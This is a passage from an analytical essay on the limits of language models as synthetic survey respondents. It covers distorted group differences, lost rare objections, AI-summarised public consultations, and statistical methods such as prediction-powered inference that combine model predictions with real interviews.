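Pew's digital twins exaggerated the differences between demographic groups, while Verasight's synthetic respondents put both parties too close to an even split. Later findings conflict in the same way. In *Necessary for What?*, the typical model produced group differences about a fifth of their real size. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found exaggerated differences using four models and two large surveys. Political views accounted for about 10% of the variation in Americans' real attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers.

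That last measure helps to explain the conflict. One can divide the variation in a set of answers into two parts:

total variation = variation between groups + variation within groups.

Eta-squared is the share of the variance in answers that lies between groups. It is 0 if the groups have the same average answer, and 1 if the groups differ but the members of each group all give the same answer. The table shows it for two equal-sized groups answering a yes-or-no question.

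| | Group A, yes | Group B, yes | Gap | Share between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real groups on opposite sides | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 4% |
| Likeliest answer for everyone | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 100% |
| Cautious probabilities, averaged | 52% | 48% | 4 points | 0.2% |
| Real groups on the same side | 70% | 55% | 15 points | 2% |
| Likeliest answer for everyone | 100% | 100% | none | no variation left |

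If a model gives every member of a group that group's most likely answer, a 20-point gap between two groups grows to 100 points when their majorities disagree and disappears when they agree. The same behavior can therefore make Democrats and Republicans look too different on one question and young and old people look identical on another.

When answers are on a scale, the share of variation between groups can also rise while the gap between their averages stays the same. Suppose two groups average 3.2 and 2.8 on a five-point scale, and answers within each have a standard deviation of 1.2. About 3% of the variation is between groups. If a model gets both averages right but reduces the standard deviation to 0.3, the share rises to 31%. A high eta-squared may therefore reflect too little variation within groups rather than an exaggerated gap between them.

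Chen and colleagues also found gaps that were too large, by a factor of two to four on average. But 60% to 69% is an extreme case. On the American questions, the median excess in the between-group share was only 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt. Some of that may be chance, because the models answered for only about 100 people per question. Even if 100 people are divided into five groups at random, the groups account for about 4% of the variation on average.

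Several differences in method could explain why Pew and Verasight disagree. Pew asked a model to complete questionnaires as particular people, and if each twin picked one answer, it would tend to pick the most likely one every time. Verasight asked for a probability for every option and averaged them, which lets a model give some weight to less likely answers. The contradictory profiles of some of Verasight's simulated people may also have pulled its estimates towards the middle.

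The output format seems the most promising of these explanations, but the evidence for it is mixed. Wang, Shan and Ku gave their models much the same kind of information as Pew gave its twins, a profile plus earlier answers, but used the probabilities of all the options and found differences that were too small. Chen and colleagues tried both formats, and asking for probabilities did not reliably reduce the exaggeration. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the American survey, the median excess was 8 points with single answers and 10 with probabilities.

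A study's findings also depend on which groups it compares. Wang, Shan and Ku counted only pairs of groups that really differed by at least 5 points, so their main figures couldn't show differences that existed only in the models' answers. Chen and colleagues looked for these false differences and found that some models produced them in up to 41% of cases on questions about values around the world. Both studies could be correct, because a model could understate real differences and also produce false ones.

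Models also differ widely from one another. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, had nine models rate, as men and as women, how harmful certain false or disputed claims could be to particular groups. On claims about abortion, one version of GPT-3.5 gave ratings 3.42 points higher as women than as men on a six-point scale. With the same prompts and claims, GPT-4's ratings were 0.07 points higher as women, and GPT-5-mini's were 0.10 points lower. Given such large differences, Pew and Verasight could have disagreed merely because they used different models.

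Verasight could easily test the format explanation by rerunning its existing personas and asking each for one answer. People who use synthetic respondents have reason to check the gap between groups and the spread within each group separately, since neither can be inferred from the topline result.

### Remedies within the model

**Base models** avoid some of the lean and flattening. In Santurkar and colleagues' test, davinci was closer than text-davinci-003 to every ideological group, from very liberal to very conservative. But ada, a very small base model, scored best of all nine models and was also the one that did not improve when told whom to imitate. A model that spreads its answers widely is never very far from any group, so a good similarity score may just reflect vagueness. Base models also had their own lean, towards moderate, lower-income and Protestant or Catholic Americans.

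**Higher sampling randomness** addresses only the flattening. A setting called temperature controls how often a model gives less likely answers. A temperature of T raises each option's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If a model assigns a 99% probability to a shopkeeper saying no, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.4 lowers this to 96%. Reaching the true 55% would take a temperature of about 23. That setting would also turn every other 99–1 split into 55–45, even for groups that really are nearly unanimous.

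Temperature can be raised much less for open answers. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that GPT-4's text became nonsense at a temperature of 1.4, and even then its answers were less varied in meaning than people's. They had more success reducing the outsider's view by replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre. This often brought the answers closer to those of real Black men and women, though not for every model. Using names can't help with groups that names don't reveal, such as people with impaired vision, who were among the worst represented.

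**Asking for distributions** works well for toplines. On a measure of distance that runs from 0 for identical splits to 1, Chen and colleagues' models scored 0.06 to 0.09 on the American survey when asked for single answers and 0.01 to 0.02 when asked for distributions. Gong and colleagues' results for direct estimation agree with this. The method did not reliably correct the between-group share, so it suits a pollster who wants the national figure better than a campaign choosing which voters to approach. The smallest model also had trouble with the format, and 85% of its distributions for the worldwide survey were unusable.

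Li and colleagues propose another way to recover variety, called **synthetic variation**. To estimate what men think, one asks the model about many narrower kinds of men and combines the answers in proportion to their numbers. The combined answers are more varied, but this is because the small groups, each nearly unanimous, disagree with each other. The method therefore adds variation between groups, which Chen and colleagues' models already had too much of. It can also make the combined result less accurate. On abortion, GPT-4 matched real women's answers about 50% of the time with a simple persona, but only about 35% of the time when the result was built up from personas with four traits.

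**Correcting the lean** takes more than an instruction. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) found that simple prompts asking models to be unbiased had only a limited effect on how they judged historical disputes between countries. More training can work, depending on the method. Liu and colleagues started with eleven versions of a model that ranged from always siding with Republicans to nearly always siding with Democrats. Further training on a roughly balanced set of example answers brought all eleven to the middle. With balanced data, another common method, which trains a model to prefer one of two answers, left them close to where they had started. Having the models reason before answering also reduced the exaggeration, but they still took on the lean of their training data.

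A model that sides with each party half the time can still be a poor synthetic respondent, because it may give the same answers whether it is simulating a Democrat or a Republican.

**Fine-tuning on survey data** addresses all three substitutions because the model learns from what members of each group said and how their answers varied. It clearly beat prompting in Suh and colleagues' test. Neumann and colleagues tried fine-tuning on a small set of human ratings and, separately, putting rated examples in the prompt. Both methods generally brought the differences between men and women closer to what one would expect.

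Neither helped much with a more basic check, which is whether a model's rating for the average person falls between its ratings for men and for women. With ordinary persona prompts, only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt passed this check on at least 80% of claims. A user can run this kind of check without interviewing anyone, for instance by asking a model about a town's shopkeepers, its other residents and the town as a whole. If the model estimates support at 40% among shopkeepers, 60% among everyone else and 70% overall, at least one of those figures must be wrong.

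## The reasons that go missing

A model could avoid all these errors, predict every group's vote exactly, and still be no help to the person drafting the proposal. Suppose two towns each plan to close their main street to cars, and in both, 70% of voters support the plan and 30% oppose it. In the first town, the opponents think the new paving costs too much. In the second, the opponents include residents who use wheelchairs and would lose the only parking from which they can reach the shops, as well as their families and others who think the plan is unfair.

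A perfect forecast would be the same for both towns, but the useful amendment is different. The first town could choose a cheaper surface, such as gravel. The second could keep a few parking bays and let drivers with disabled permits through. Gravel would make things worse there, because wheelchairs get stuck in it. Both plans would pass without amendment, so a campaign that only wants to win may not care about this difference. The second town's planner should, because changing the plan costs much less before the street is built.

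### Objections as evidence

An objection can be treated as a sign that the person who makes it will probably vote no, or as a claim about the proposal, which is true or false however many people make it. If a plan would remove the only accessible parking, the planner learns most of what there is to know about the problem from the first resident who points it out. Another 300 residents with the same objection would matter a great deal to the vote but add little to the planner's knowledge. The number of people who give a reason is therefore a poor guide to how useful that reason is for designing the proposal.

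This is an old argument for listening to dissent. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that even a mistaken opinion often contains part of the truth, so people who silence the opinion lose that part. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), John Dewey compared citizens to people wearing shoes, who know best where the shoes pinch even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix them. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) similarly suggests that the quality of public decisions depends on the experiences of the people they affect.

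*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of American kidney transplants. In the early 2000s, the allocation system took account of how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant would probably add. Critics objected that it was unfair to older patients and overlooked how urgent some cases were. After many rounds of public consultation, a new formula weighed ten factors, and both doctors and patient groups praised it. The process took 20 years, which helps explain the interest in using language models for some of this work.

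The argument has limits. Some objections are false, and some are bargaining positions. Others are preferences, such as wanting to park outside the bakery, and can reasonably be counted like votes. The argument also doesn't rule out help from machines. If the truth of an objection doesn't depend on who makes it, a model's objection is as good as a resident's once somebody has checked it. But a resident who describes getting stuck at a particular kerb is reporting something that happened, which is some evidence even before anyone checks it, while the same sentence from a synthetic respondent is a guess about what might happen.

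### Machine comments on real rules

American law treats objections partly as evidence. Before a federal agency issues a rule, it has to invite "data, views, or arguments" from the public, and courts expect it to answer significant comments. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments and found that agencies use them. Agencies took wording directly into the final rule from 11% of comments on provisions they later modified and 26% of comments on provisions they added.

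The researchers then asked five models how each of 558 proposed rules should change, and compared the answers with the public's comments. With a plain prompt, GPT-5 made 38% of the points that people had made, and 18% of its points matched a person's. Most of the models' other points were on a subject that people had raised but made an argument nobody had used. The low match shows that the models' comments are a poor substitute for the public's, but it doesn't prove that they are poor comments, since an argument nobody used can still be right.

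The kinds of argument also differed. The table compares GPT-5-mini's points with people's.

| Share of points | People | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments about procedure | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Arguments about values | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Arguments from experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Recommend a modification | 43.8% | 85.9% |
| Oppose the proposal | 30.4% | 5.1% |

Points like the wheelchair users' would often be arguments from experience, which were about seven times as common in people's comments as in the model's. The models' comments resembled real ones much more in style and framing than in substance, so an official could easily mistake them for a fair sample of public concerns.

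When GPT-5 wrote as seven kinds of commenter, such as a labour union or an industry group, it covered 60% of the points people made, up from 38%. Much of the gain came from writing more, since most models produced three to six times as many points with these personas. But the personas did not bring the models much closer to particular groups' concerns. About three-quarters of the unions' points were about safety, compared with 6% of the models' points.

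Spangher and colleagues conclude that the models lack information rather than instructions. In a test they cite, when GPT-5 received facts from comments on other rules, the share of its points that matched a person's rose from 18% to 25%, but the share of people's points that it covered fell from 38% to 29%. The extra information seems to have made its comments more realistic but less complete. Many of the real comments were online before the companies trained these models, so any effect of leakage into the training data would have been to make the scores too high.

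### Answers that no synthetic respondent gives

Surveys often ask for reasons by listing them and telling people to select all that apply. Verasight's test of GPT-5.2 included several questions in this format, though not all were about reasons. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, found that the model usually picked only one or two of the options. Of 77 options, 27 were chosen by more than 5% of people but fewer than 1% of synthetic respondents, and 24 of them were chosen by no synthetic respondents at all. In the worst case, 40% of people selected an option that none of 1,000 synthetic respondents chose.

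Answers also disappeared when respondents could choose only one. Verasight asked how often it had been easy to get health care in the past six months.

| Answer | Real participants | Synthetic respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 43% | 0% |
| Usually | 35% | 40% |
| Sometimes | 15% | 60% |
| Never | 7% | 0% |

The synthetic answers make access look worse than it was for most people, but they also leave out everyone who never found it easy, the people a health planner would probably most want to hear from. Every synthetic respondent with an income below $50,000 answered "sometimes", while 40% of the real participants in that group answered "always" and 10% answered "never". The model had to pick one answer per person, and asking it for the probability of each answer might have recovered some of the missing ones.

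Free-text answers can hide the same problem because each one looks detailed. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compares human and machine answers to a question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The typical machine answer covered four themes, while the typical human answer covered only one. But the machine answers were much more alike in meaning, and 11% of them asked for the data to be deleted, compared with 30% of the human answers. The study is about survey participants who let a chatbot answer for them, so it is indirect evidence about synthetic respondents.

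Fine-tuning may bring back some of the variety. Huang, Sepulvado and Lerner (2025), in *LLMs Don't Respond Like Humans*, asked about 1,000 Americans what AI meant to them, then trained GPT-3.5 on 100 of the answers. The model's answers became closer to people's in length and vocabulary, and ranged from "AI is the future!" to "hype". These measures cover the form of the answers, so they can't show whether the model gave the same reasons as people, or gave them about as often.

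### The arithmetic of rare reasons

If a share p of people would give a certain reason, the chance of hearing it at least once in n randomly chosen interviews is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 2% of people hold a reason, the chance that at least one of 150 interviewees holds it is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. The same formula works for synthetic respondents, but with the 2% replaced by the rate at which the model produces the reason, which may be far lower.

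| | Rate per answer | Answers | Chance of at least one mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 2% | 150 | 95% |
| Interviews that reach half as many of these people | 1% | 150 | 78% |
| Synthetic respondents | 0.1% | 1,000 | 63% |
| Synthetic respondents | 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% |
| Synthetic respondents | 0% | any number | 0% |

Generating 3,000 synthetic answers is easy, but finding the reason in them is not. On average, about three of them would mention it, as many as in 150 good interviews. Someone has to notice those three answers and decide whether they reflect a real concern or a quirk of the model, whereas an interviewer can ask the person to explain.

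A larger sample doesn't help if the model never produces the reason. This could easily happen with a model that always gives a group's most common answer, which Li and colleagues showed to be the best strategy for matching individuals. Whether the reason appears also depends on the personas. A model might mention kerbs and parking bays every time it answers as a wheelchair user, but a persona that lists only age, education and party wouldn't prompt it to.

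Interviews can miss people too. If a council holds its meetings up a flight of stairs, wheelchair users will be less likely to attend. The second row of the table shows the effect of reaching them half as often as everyone else. The council can correct this by seeking them out, and even a few real answers are useful. The 100 answers that Huang and colleagues used for training would have an 87% chance of including a reason that 2% of people give, and someone could find it by reading them.

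### Summaries of consultations

In a large consultation, people have already given their reasons, but officials may not have time to read them all. A model that summarises the replies can leave out the rare reasons.

Canada's government used four language models, with human review, to analyse 64,600 responses to a consultation on its AI strategy. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) examines the official six-sentence summaries of two topics, education and trust. Mahajan scored each participant's response by its similarity to the closest sentence in the summary. On average, responses scored 8 to 9% lower against the official summaries than against six randomly chosen responses. Part of that gap may be due to style, since people's answers probably resemble one another more than they resemble official prose.

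Mahajan also reports that the summaries effectively excluded 16.9% of participants on education and 15.3% on trust. These percentages are weak evidence, because the study defines exclusion as a score more than one standard deviation below the average, and about 16% of scores in any normal distribution fall that low.

The share of people who fell below the line varied widely by group. On trust, it was 88% in a group that expressed distrust of technology and its oversight, 79% in a group that criticised the use of technology in schools, and zero in a group that wrote about skills for the workforce. Mahajan calls the pattern unambiguous, but fewer than 1% of a group sceptical of AI in education fell below the line, while half of a group that wanted more transparency and regulation did. The audit also has no comparison with a summary written by people, who might have dropped the same views.

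Another comparison suggests that a model may keep disagreement in a summary when someone asks for it, and that officials can lose it through their instructions or editing. The same consultation produced 32 papers from an expert committee, which the government also summarised with AI. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) had ChatGPT and Perplexity summarise the same papers, asking for the main areas of disagreement as well as the main themes. The experts disagreed about how quickly and how broadly to regulate AI, but the government's version presented trust as a settled objective.

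The most favourable evidence comes from Britain, where a government team built a tool called Consult. It finds common themes in consultation responses and officials approve or edit the list. A language model then assigns each response to one or more themes. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tested the tool on a consultation about disability benefits. Human reviewers left its choice of themes unchanged for 73% of 70,738 responses, while two reviewers agreed with each other on 65% of a smaller set. The tool's accuracy did not differ between disabled and non-disabled respondents.

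That comparison favours Consult, because the reviewers were correcting its choices instead of starting from scratch. If two reviewers each change a different quarter of the choices, each agrees with Consult 75% of the time, but they agree with each other only 50% of the time. The reviewers added about three times as many themes as they removed, so the tool missed themes more often than it assigned wrong ones.

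The evaluation provides little information about rare reasons. Its check of theme rankings excluded themes with fewer than 5% of the responses to a question. Reviewers marked 4.5% of responses, about 3,200, as raising something outside the agreed list. Incubator for AI reasonably takes this as a sign that the list had no major gaps, but an unusual and important objection would be among those 3,200. Only the human reviewers could use that label, so officials who relied on the tool alone would not have a separate set of these responses to read.

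*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests the treatment of minorities more directly. For each of two questions, 18 models summarised 1,000 opinions, and a program trained on human ratings scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1. Opinions from people who thought they held a minority view scored lower than the rest, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes life. Opinions with unusual content also scored lower, by 0.03 and 0.04 respectively. Randomly chosen opinions differed from the rest by at most 0.002, so comparing a small group with a large one doesn't explain the effect.

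A gap of 0.08 is about the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models. The two kinds of minority overlapped by less than 10%, because many people who felt alone in their opinion had written something quite common. Asking people whether they belong to a minority would therefore miss most of the unusual reasons.

### Starting from what people wrote

Some systems use language models to work with people's own statements instead of predicting them. The best known is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and built at Google DeepMind. It tries to write a statement that a divided group can endorse. Tessler and colleagues describe the steps:

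1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A ranked-choice voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The members criticise the winning statement, the system revises it, and they vote again.

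*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that about 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements, and Tessler and colleagues write that these statements won more support than human mediators' statements did. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and the revised statements gave the minority more weight than that. So minorities seem to have benefited most from the chance to criticise a draft. The process still uses predictions, but each one starts from something the person wrote, and the person can reject the result.

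*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas did not make consensus its purpose. Palomo Hernández points out that choosing what to optimise already builds in a view of what deliberation is for. For a planner, the more practical worry is that a statement can win wide support by leaving out the objection that would have led to a better plan. The designers could reduce this risk by changing the voting rule, and an earlier version of the system tried a rule that considered only the most dissatisfied participant. The system also gives participants no information, as *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes, so the statement won't mention the parking bays if nobody in the group knows about them.

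Generative social choice aims for a short list of statements that together represent the whole group. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to predict whether each participant would agree with a new statement, and to write statements that a particular subset of participants would like. A voting rule then chooses which statements to include. According to a follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), the earlier work produced five statements that faithfully represent Americans' views on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. The mathematical guarantee of fairness assumes the model's answers are perfect, which they won't be.

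Fairness here also depends on the size of the group. One common standard, justified representation, applies to any group of at least n ÷ k people who all agree with some possible statement, where n is the number of participants and k is the number of statements on the list. At least one member of the group must agree with something on the list. With 1,000 participants and five statements, this protects groups of 200 or more. It would cover the 30% who oppose each street closure, so the lists could show that one town objects to the cost and the other to the loss of access. A group of 2% would have no guarantee unless the list had at least 50 statements.

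### Lists of possible objections

Models can also suggest objections that a consultation's organisers had not thought of. GPT-5's personas covered 60% of the points that people made about federal rules, which is a good result for a checklist. An agency could use such a list to fix some faults in a draft before publishing it.

Smaller studies give examples. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026), researchers practised their interviews on simulated people. One researcher valued hearing a clinician's perspective, because real clinicians were hard to reach and unlikely to be in the real study. *Synthetic Founders* (2025) compares the concerns of startup founders with those of personas. The personas warned that customers might resist a new product in a market with a history of failures, which no real founder mentioned, but they didn't share the founders'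 scepticism of extremely ambitious ideas. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) argues that open questions are better for finding new reasons than fixed options, which limit the model to ideas the designer already had.

This use doesn't require the model to get the distribution of opinion right. Jang and colleagues built agents from participants in a 2017 Korean deliberative poll, in which citizens gave their opinions before and after discussion. The agents reproduced neither the initial opinions nor how they changed, but Jang and colleagues still suggest this use.

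A model asked who might lose out from closing a street to cars would very likely mention wheelchair users and would probably mention the cost too, but it would give both towns much the same list. To find out which objection applies, someone has to look at the street or ask the people who use it. The list can also affect what organisers notice. Some of the researchers who rehearsed with simulated people worried that the simulated themes would shape what they expected to hear in real interviews. A council could guard against this by asking residents an open question before showing them the model's list.

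## Combining model predictions with real answers

A pollster who can afford a few hundred interviews can combine them with a model's predictions. The interviews can be used to correct the predictions, and adding the corrected predictions can improve the estimate, as it did for the small Brazilian samples. With a proper random sample, the combined estimate is as trustworthy as one from the interviews alone, even if the model is poor. With current models, it is usually only slightly more precise than the interviews alone.

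### Correcting the model's average

The best-known method is **prediction-powered inference**, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed for many kinds of data, including satellite images and proteins. Suppose a city of 50,000 adults plans to close its main street to cars.

1. A model predicts how likely each adult is to support the plan, using facts the city has about everyone, such as age and district. The predictions average 70%.
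2. The city asks 500 randomly chosen adults, and 62% support the plan.
3. The model's predictions for those same 500 people average 71%, so they are 9 points too high.
4. The city subtracts 9 points from the average for all adults, which gives 61%.

In symbols, with Y for a real answer (1 for support, 0 for opposition) and f for the prediction,

estimate = average of f over the large group + average of (Y − f) over those who answered.

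The survey alone would have given 62%. The estimate is a point lower because the model predicted slightly more support among the people sampled (71%) than in the city as a whole (70%). The predictions therefore adjust only for chance differences between the sample and the city.

The estimate is unbiased because the average prediction for a random sample equals, in expectation, the average prediction for the whole group. The formula adds this average once and subtracts it once, which leaves the average of the real answers. For example, a useless model that predicted 100% support for everyone would be 38 points too high among the 500 people surveyed, and the estimate would be 100 − 38 = 62%, the same as the survey.

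*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) points out that survey statisticians have used this formula since the 1970s. Their predictions usually came from a regression on census data, whereas in newer work the predictions often come from a language model. In both cases, the guarantee comes from the random sample.

### How much the predictions add

If n people answer and the large group is itself a sample of N people, the variance of the estimate is approximately

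Var(f) ÷ N + Var(Y − f) ÷ n.

Predictions take little compute, so N can be large enough to make the first term negligible. The variance of the survey alone is Var(Y) ÷ n, so the predictions help only if the model's errors vary less from person to person than the answers do.

The model's errors often vary more than the answers themselves. Suppose opinion is evenly split, and the model predicts a definite yes for half the people and a definite no for the rest, with a correlation of 0.2 between predictions and answers. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, the variance of the answers is 0.25, but the variance of the errors is 0.25 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.40. Combining 500 answers with the predictions would then give an estimate about as precise as one from 310 answers alone.

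The solution is to give the predictions a weight, λ:

estimate = average of Y + λ × (average of f over the large group − average of f over those who answered).

A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. The variance is smallest when λ = Cov(Y, f) ÷ Var(f), which is 0.2 in this example. It then equals Var(Y) × (1 − r²) ÷ n, where r is the correlation between predictions and answers. The survey is as precise as one with

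n ÷ (1 − r²)

real answers. At r = 0.5, 500 answers are worth 500 ÷ 0.75 = 667. At r = 0.2, they are worth only 500 ÷ 0.96 = 521. On an evenly split question, the margin of error falls from 4.4 points to 3.8 in the first case and 4.3 in the second.

Reported correlations are mostly closer to 0.2 than to 0.5. Wei and Zhu's *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) measured the gain in precision for 83 outcomes from two American surveys, one on opinions and one on health. For the large group, they used census data on more than three million people. The table compares their results with Peng and colleagues' results for digital twins. Correlations marked "implied" are calculated from the reported gain in precision.

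| Source of predictions | Outcome | Correlation | Value of 500 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Self-rated health | 0.44 | 622 |
| Statistical model trained on past surveys | Health, average | 0.33 (implied) | 561 |
| Statistical model trained on past surveys | Opinions, average | 0.26 (implied) | 538 |
| Digital twins | 164 outcomes, average | 0.20 | 521 |
| Best language model | Opinions, average | 0.16 (implied) | 514 |

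Verasight charges about $4.50 per interview for 15,000 interviews. At that price, the 21 extra answers from the digital twins would be worth about $95, possibly less than the cost of generating the predictions. Interviews with a true random sample cost more, so the saving would be larger.

Some questions gain much more than average. In Wei and Zhu's test, the largest gains among the opinion survey's questions, including one on legalising marijuana, were 21% to 23%. Predictions of how Americans vote would bring larger gains. If GPT-3 really predicted 86% to 89% of votes correctly in an evenly divided electorate, the ordinary correlation would be 0.72 to 0.78, and 500 answers combined with predictions would give as precise an estimate as more than 1,000 answers alone. But the city would need to know every voter's party and ideology, which GPT-3 was given, and weighting the sample by party would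 achieve much of the same gain.

This need for information about everyone also rules out predictions based on detailed knowledge of each person. A pollster can build a digital twin of someone who gave a two-hour interview, but not of the other 49,500 people in the city. *Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026) finds that context beyond demographics makes the predictions significantly more accurate. Wei and Zhu could use only information that appeared in both the surveys and the census, such as age, education, occupation and income.

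### Accurate on average, but no help

A model can estimate overall support accurately without improving an estimate based on real answers. If 62% of the city supports the plan and the model gives every adult a 62% chance of supporting it, its overall estimate is exactly right. But because its predictions are the same for everyone, they can't show whether the sample is unusually favourable. A model that is 20 points too high for everyone but ranks people well by how likely they are to support the plan is much more useful, because the correction removes the 20 points.

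*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) found this in practice, using GPT-4o's answers as digital twins of more than 2,000 Americans on 68 questions from behavioural economics. On one group of questions, the twins ranked fourth of 14 for accuracy, but the best weight for their predictions was almost zero. Across all 68 questions, giving the predictions full weight raised the average variance from 0.110 to 0.123, while the best weights reduced it by only 4.1%, about what a correlation of 0.2 would achieve.

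For 26 of the 68 questions, the best weight was exactly zero. It was also zero for 40 of 133 questions from the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, for which Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied the predictions. On vote choice, Ukraine and Gaza, Gemini often gave nearly the same answer for everyone. Flattening therefore makes predictions less useful even when real answers are available to correct the model, because it removes the differences between people.

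The formula uses the correlation between predictions and answers across people on a single question. Hewitt and colleagues' 0.85 is the correlation between predicted and actual effects across different experiments, so it can't be used to calculate the value of 500 interviews.

*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) uses an "equivalent sample size", which is the number of real answers a standard algorithm must train on to predict as well as the language model. For self-rated health, Wei and Zhu's results put this at a little under 1,000 for GPT-5-mini. This figure is easily confused with the number of interviews the model adds to a poll, but a pollster with 500 interviews gains the equivalent of only about 120 more. A new question, though, has no past answers to train on, so a language model may be the best predictor available.

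### Experiments with people and predictions

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies the same idea to experiments, treating people's answers as the standard and the model's as extra observations that may or may not be informative. This could correct the exaggerated effects that models tend to predict. Suppose the city shows 250 people the original plan and another 250 a version that keeps the bus route, and the model predicts that the change adds 6 points of support. If its predictions are 7 points higher than the real answers for the original plan and 10 points higher for the amended one, the corrected effect is 6 + 7 − 10 = 3 points.

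The corrected effect is still imprecise. With 250 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 8.8 points, and adding model predictions that have a correlation of 0.5 with real answers reduces it only to 7.6. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 2,130 people per group without the model and 1,600 with it.

Each version also needs its own correction. Mozer shows that if researchers pool the errors from both groups and apply the average to each, the correction cancels when they subtract one group from the other. The model's original 6-point difference remains. More interviews wouldn't remove this bias, which equals the difference between the two groups' errors whatever the sample size. The same mistake would distort a comparison between shopkeepers and other residents.

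Comparisons between groups tend to gain less precision from model predictions than overall results do. Wei and Zhu's statistical model made the estimate of average opinion 7.5% more efficient, but made the estimated difference between men and women only 1.3% more efficient. For researchers planning to combine human answers with model predictions, *mixedsubjects* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) provides free software with seven ways to estimate an effect and a tool for dividing a budget between the two.

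### Small groups and biased panels

If shopkeepers make up 4% of the city, a sample of 500 includes about 20 of them. If the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.5 with real answers, adding them would make the estimate as precise as one from 27 shopkeepers, and the margin of error would still be around 19 points. The correlation is also hard to estimate from 20 people, so the pollster wouldn't know how much weight to give the predictions.

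In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) present a method for questions with only a few real answers. It uses related questions to learn how the model's scores correspond to real answers, adjusts the scores, then corrects them with the few real answers to the question being studied. They prove that in large samples this improves on giving the unadjusted scores the best weight only if the relationship between scores and answers is curved. For example, a model might be accurate for people who are nearly undecided but far too confident about everyone else. The method narrowed the margins of error in an audit of chatbots' answers about the 2024 election.

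Market researchers often use a cruder approach called **boosting**, which STRAT7's *Synthetic data is this as good as it gets* describes as adding artificial respondents to a sample that is too small. A model trained on the real answers generates these respondents. Turning 20 shopkeepers into 200 this way adds no new information about shopkeepers, but software that counts all 200 as people will report a much smaller margin of error. Research Live's *Synthetic data survey responses 'significantly different' to humans, finds study* reports a recommendation to cap synthetic respondents at 10% to 20% of the sample. A cap limits the error but doesn't remove it. If 100 of 500 respondents are synthetic and their answers are 15 points too favourable, the total is still 3 points too high.

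Biased samples are a problem for every method here. Suppose 60% of the city supports the plan, but opponents are twice as likely to answer the survey. Support among those who answer will be about 43%. If the model correctly gives every adult a 60% chance of support, the correction will wrongly lower the estimate from 60% to 43%. Predictions that distinguish supporters from opponents would remove some of this bias, but only as much as the facts in people's profiles can explain. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) uses housing data to show that when the chance of observing an answer depends on the answer itself, all the methods it tests are biased, including using the real answers alone. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover most cheap online polls, because their participants volunteer.

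Song and colleagues also warn against using the same answers to train a model and to correct it, because the model's errors then look smaller than they are and the margin of error comes out too narrow. A pollster who fine-tunes a model on some of the 500 interviews should correct it with the others. Ordinary leakage is much less of a problem here than in a backtest. If memorizing a published poll shifts all of a model's predictions by the same amount, the correction removes the shift.

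### Reading what people have posted

In *Artificially intelligent opinion polling*, Cerina and Duch (2026) use a model to gather data on real people rather than to invent respondents. The model reads the social-media accounts of people who had recently posted about the candidates in the 2020 US presidential election, and records each person's likely age, sex, other traits and vote.

These people are far from a random sample of voters, so the second stage reweights them using multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP). This common polling method pools data from similar people and places and matches the result to the census. Cerina and Duch also add a term to correct for severely biased online samples. They report state estimates about as accurate as those of polling aggregators such as FiveThirtyEight.

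The method has a clear advantage over synthetic respondents, because new posts can reveal changes of opinion that happened after the model's training. But it has no random sample of real answers to measure its error against, so its accuracy depends on the reweighting and the correction term being right. The model's labels tended to agree with those of human raters, but both could be wrong about how the account's owner voted. The 2020 test was also a backtest, unlike the same researchers' 2024 poll.

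### Questions nobody has answered yet

Correcting a model's prediction for a question requires some real answers to that question. Applying a correction from another question is risky. In Verasight's first test, GPT-4o-mini underestimated approval of Trump by 3 points. Adding 3 points to the synthetic result on zoning would have raised it from 59% to 62%, but real support was 28%.

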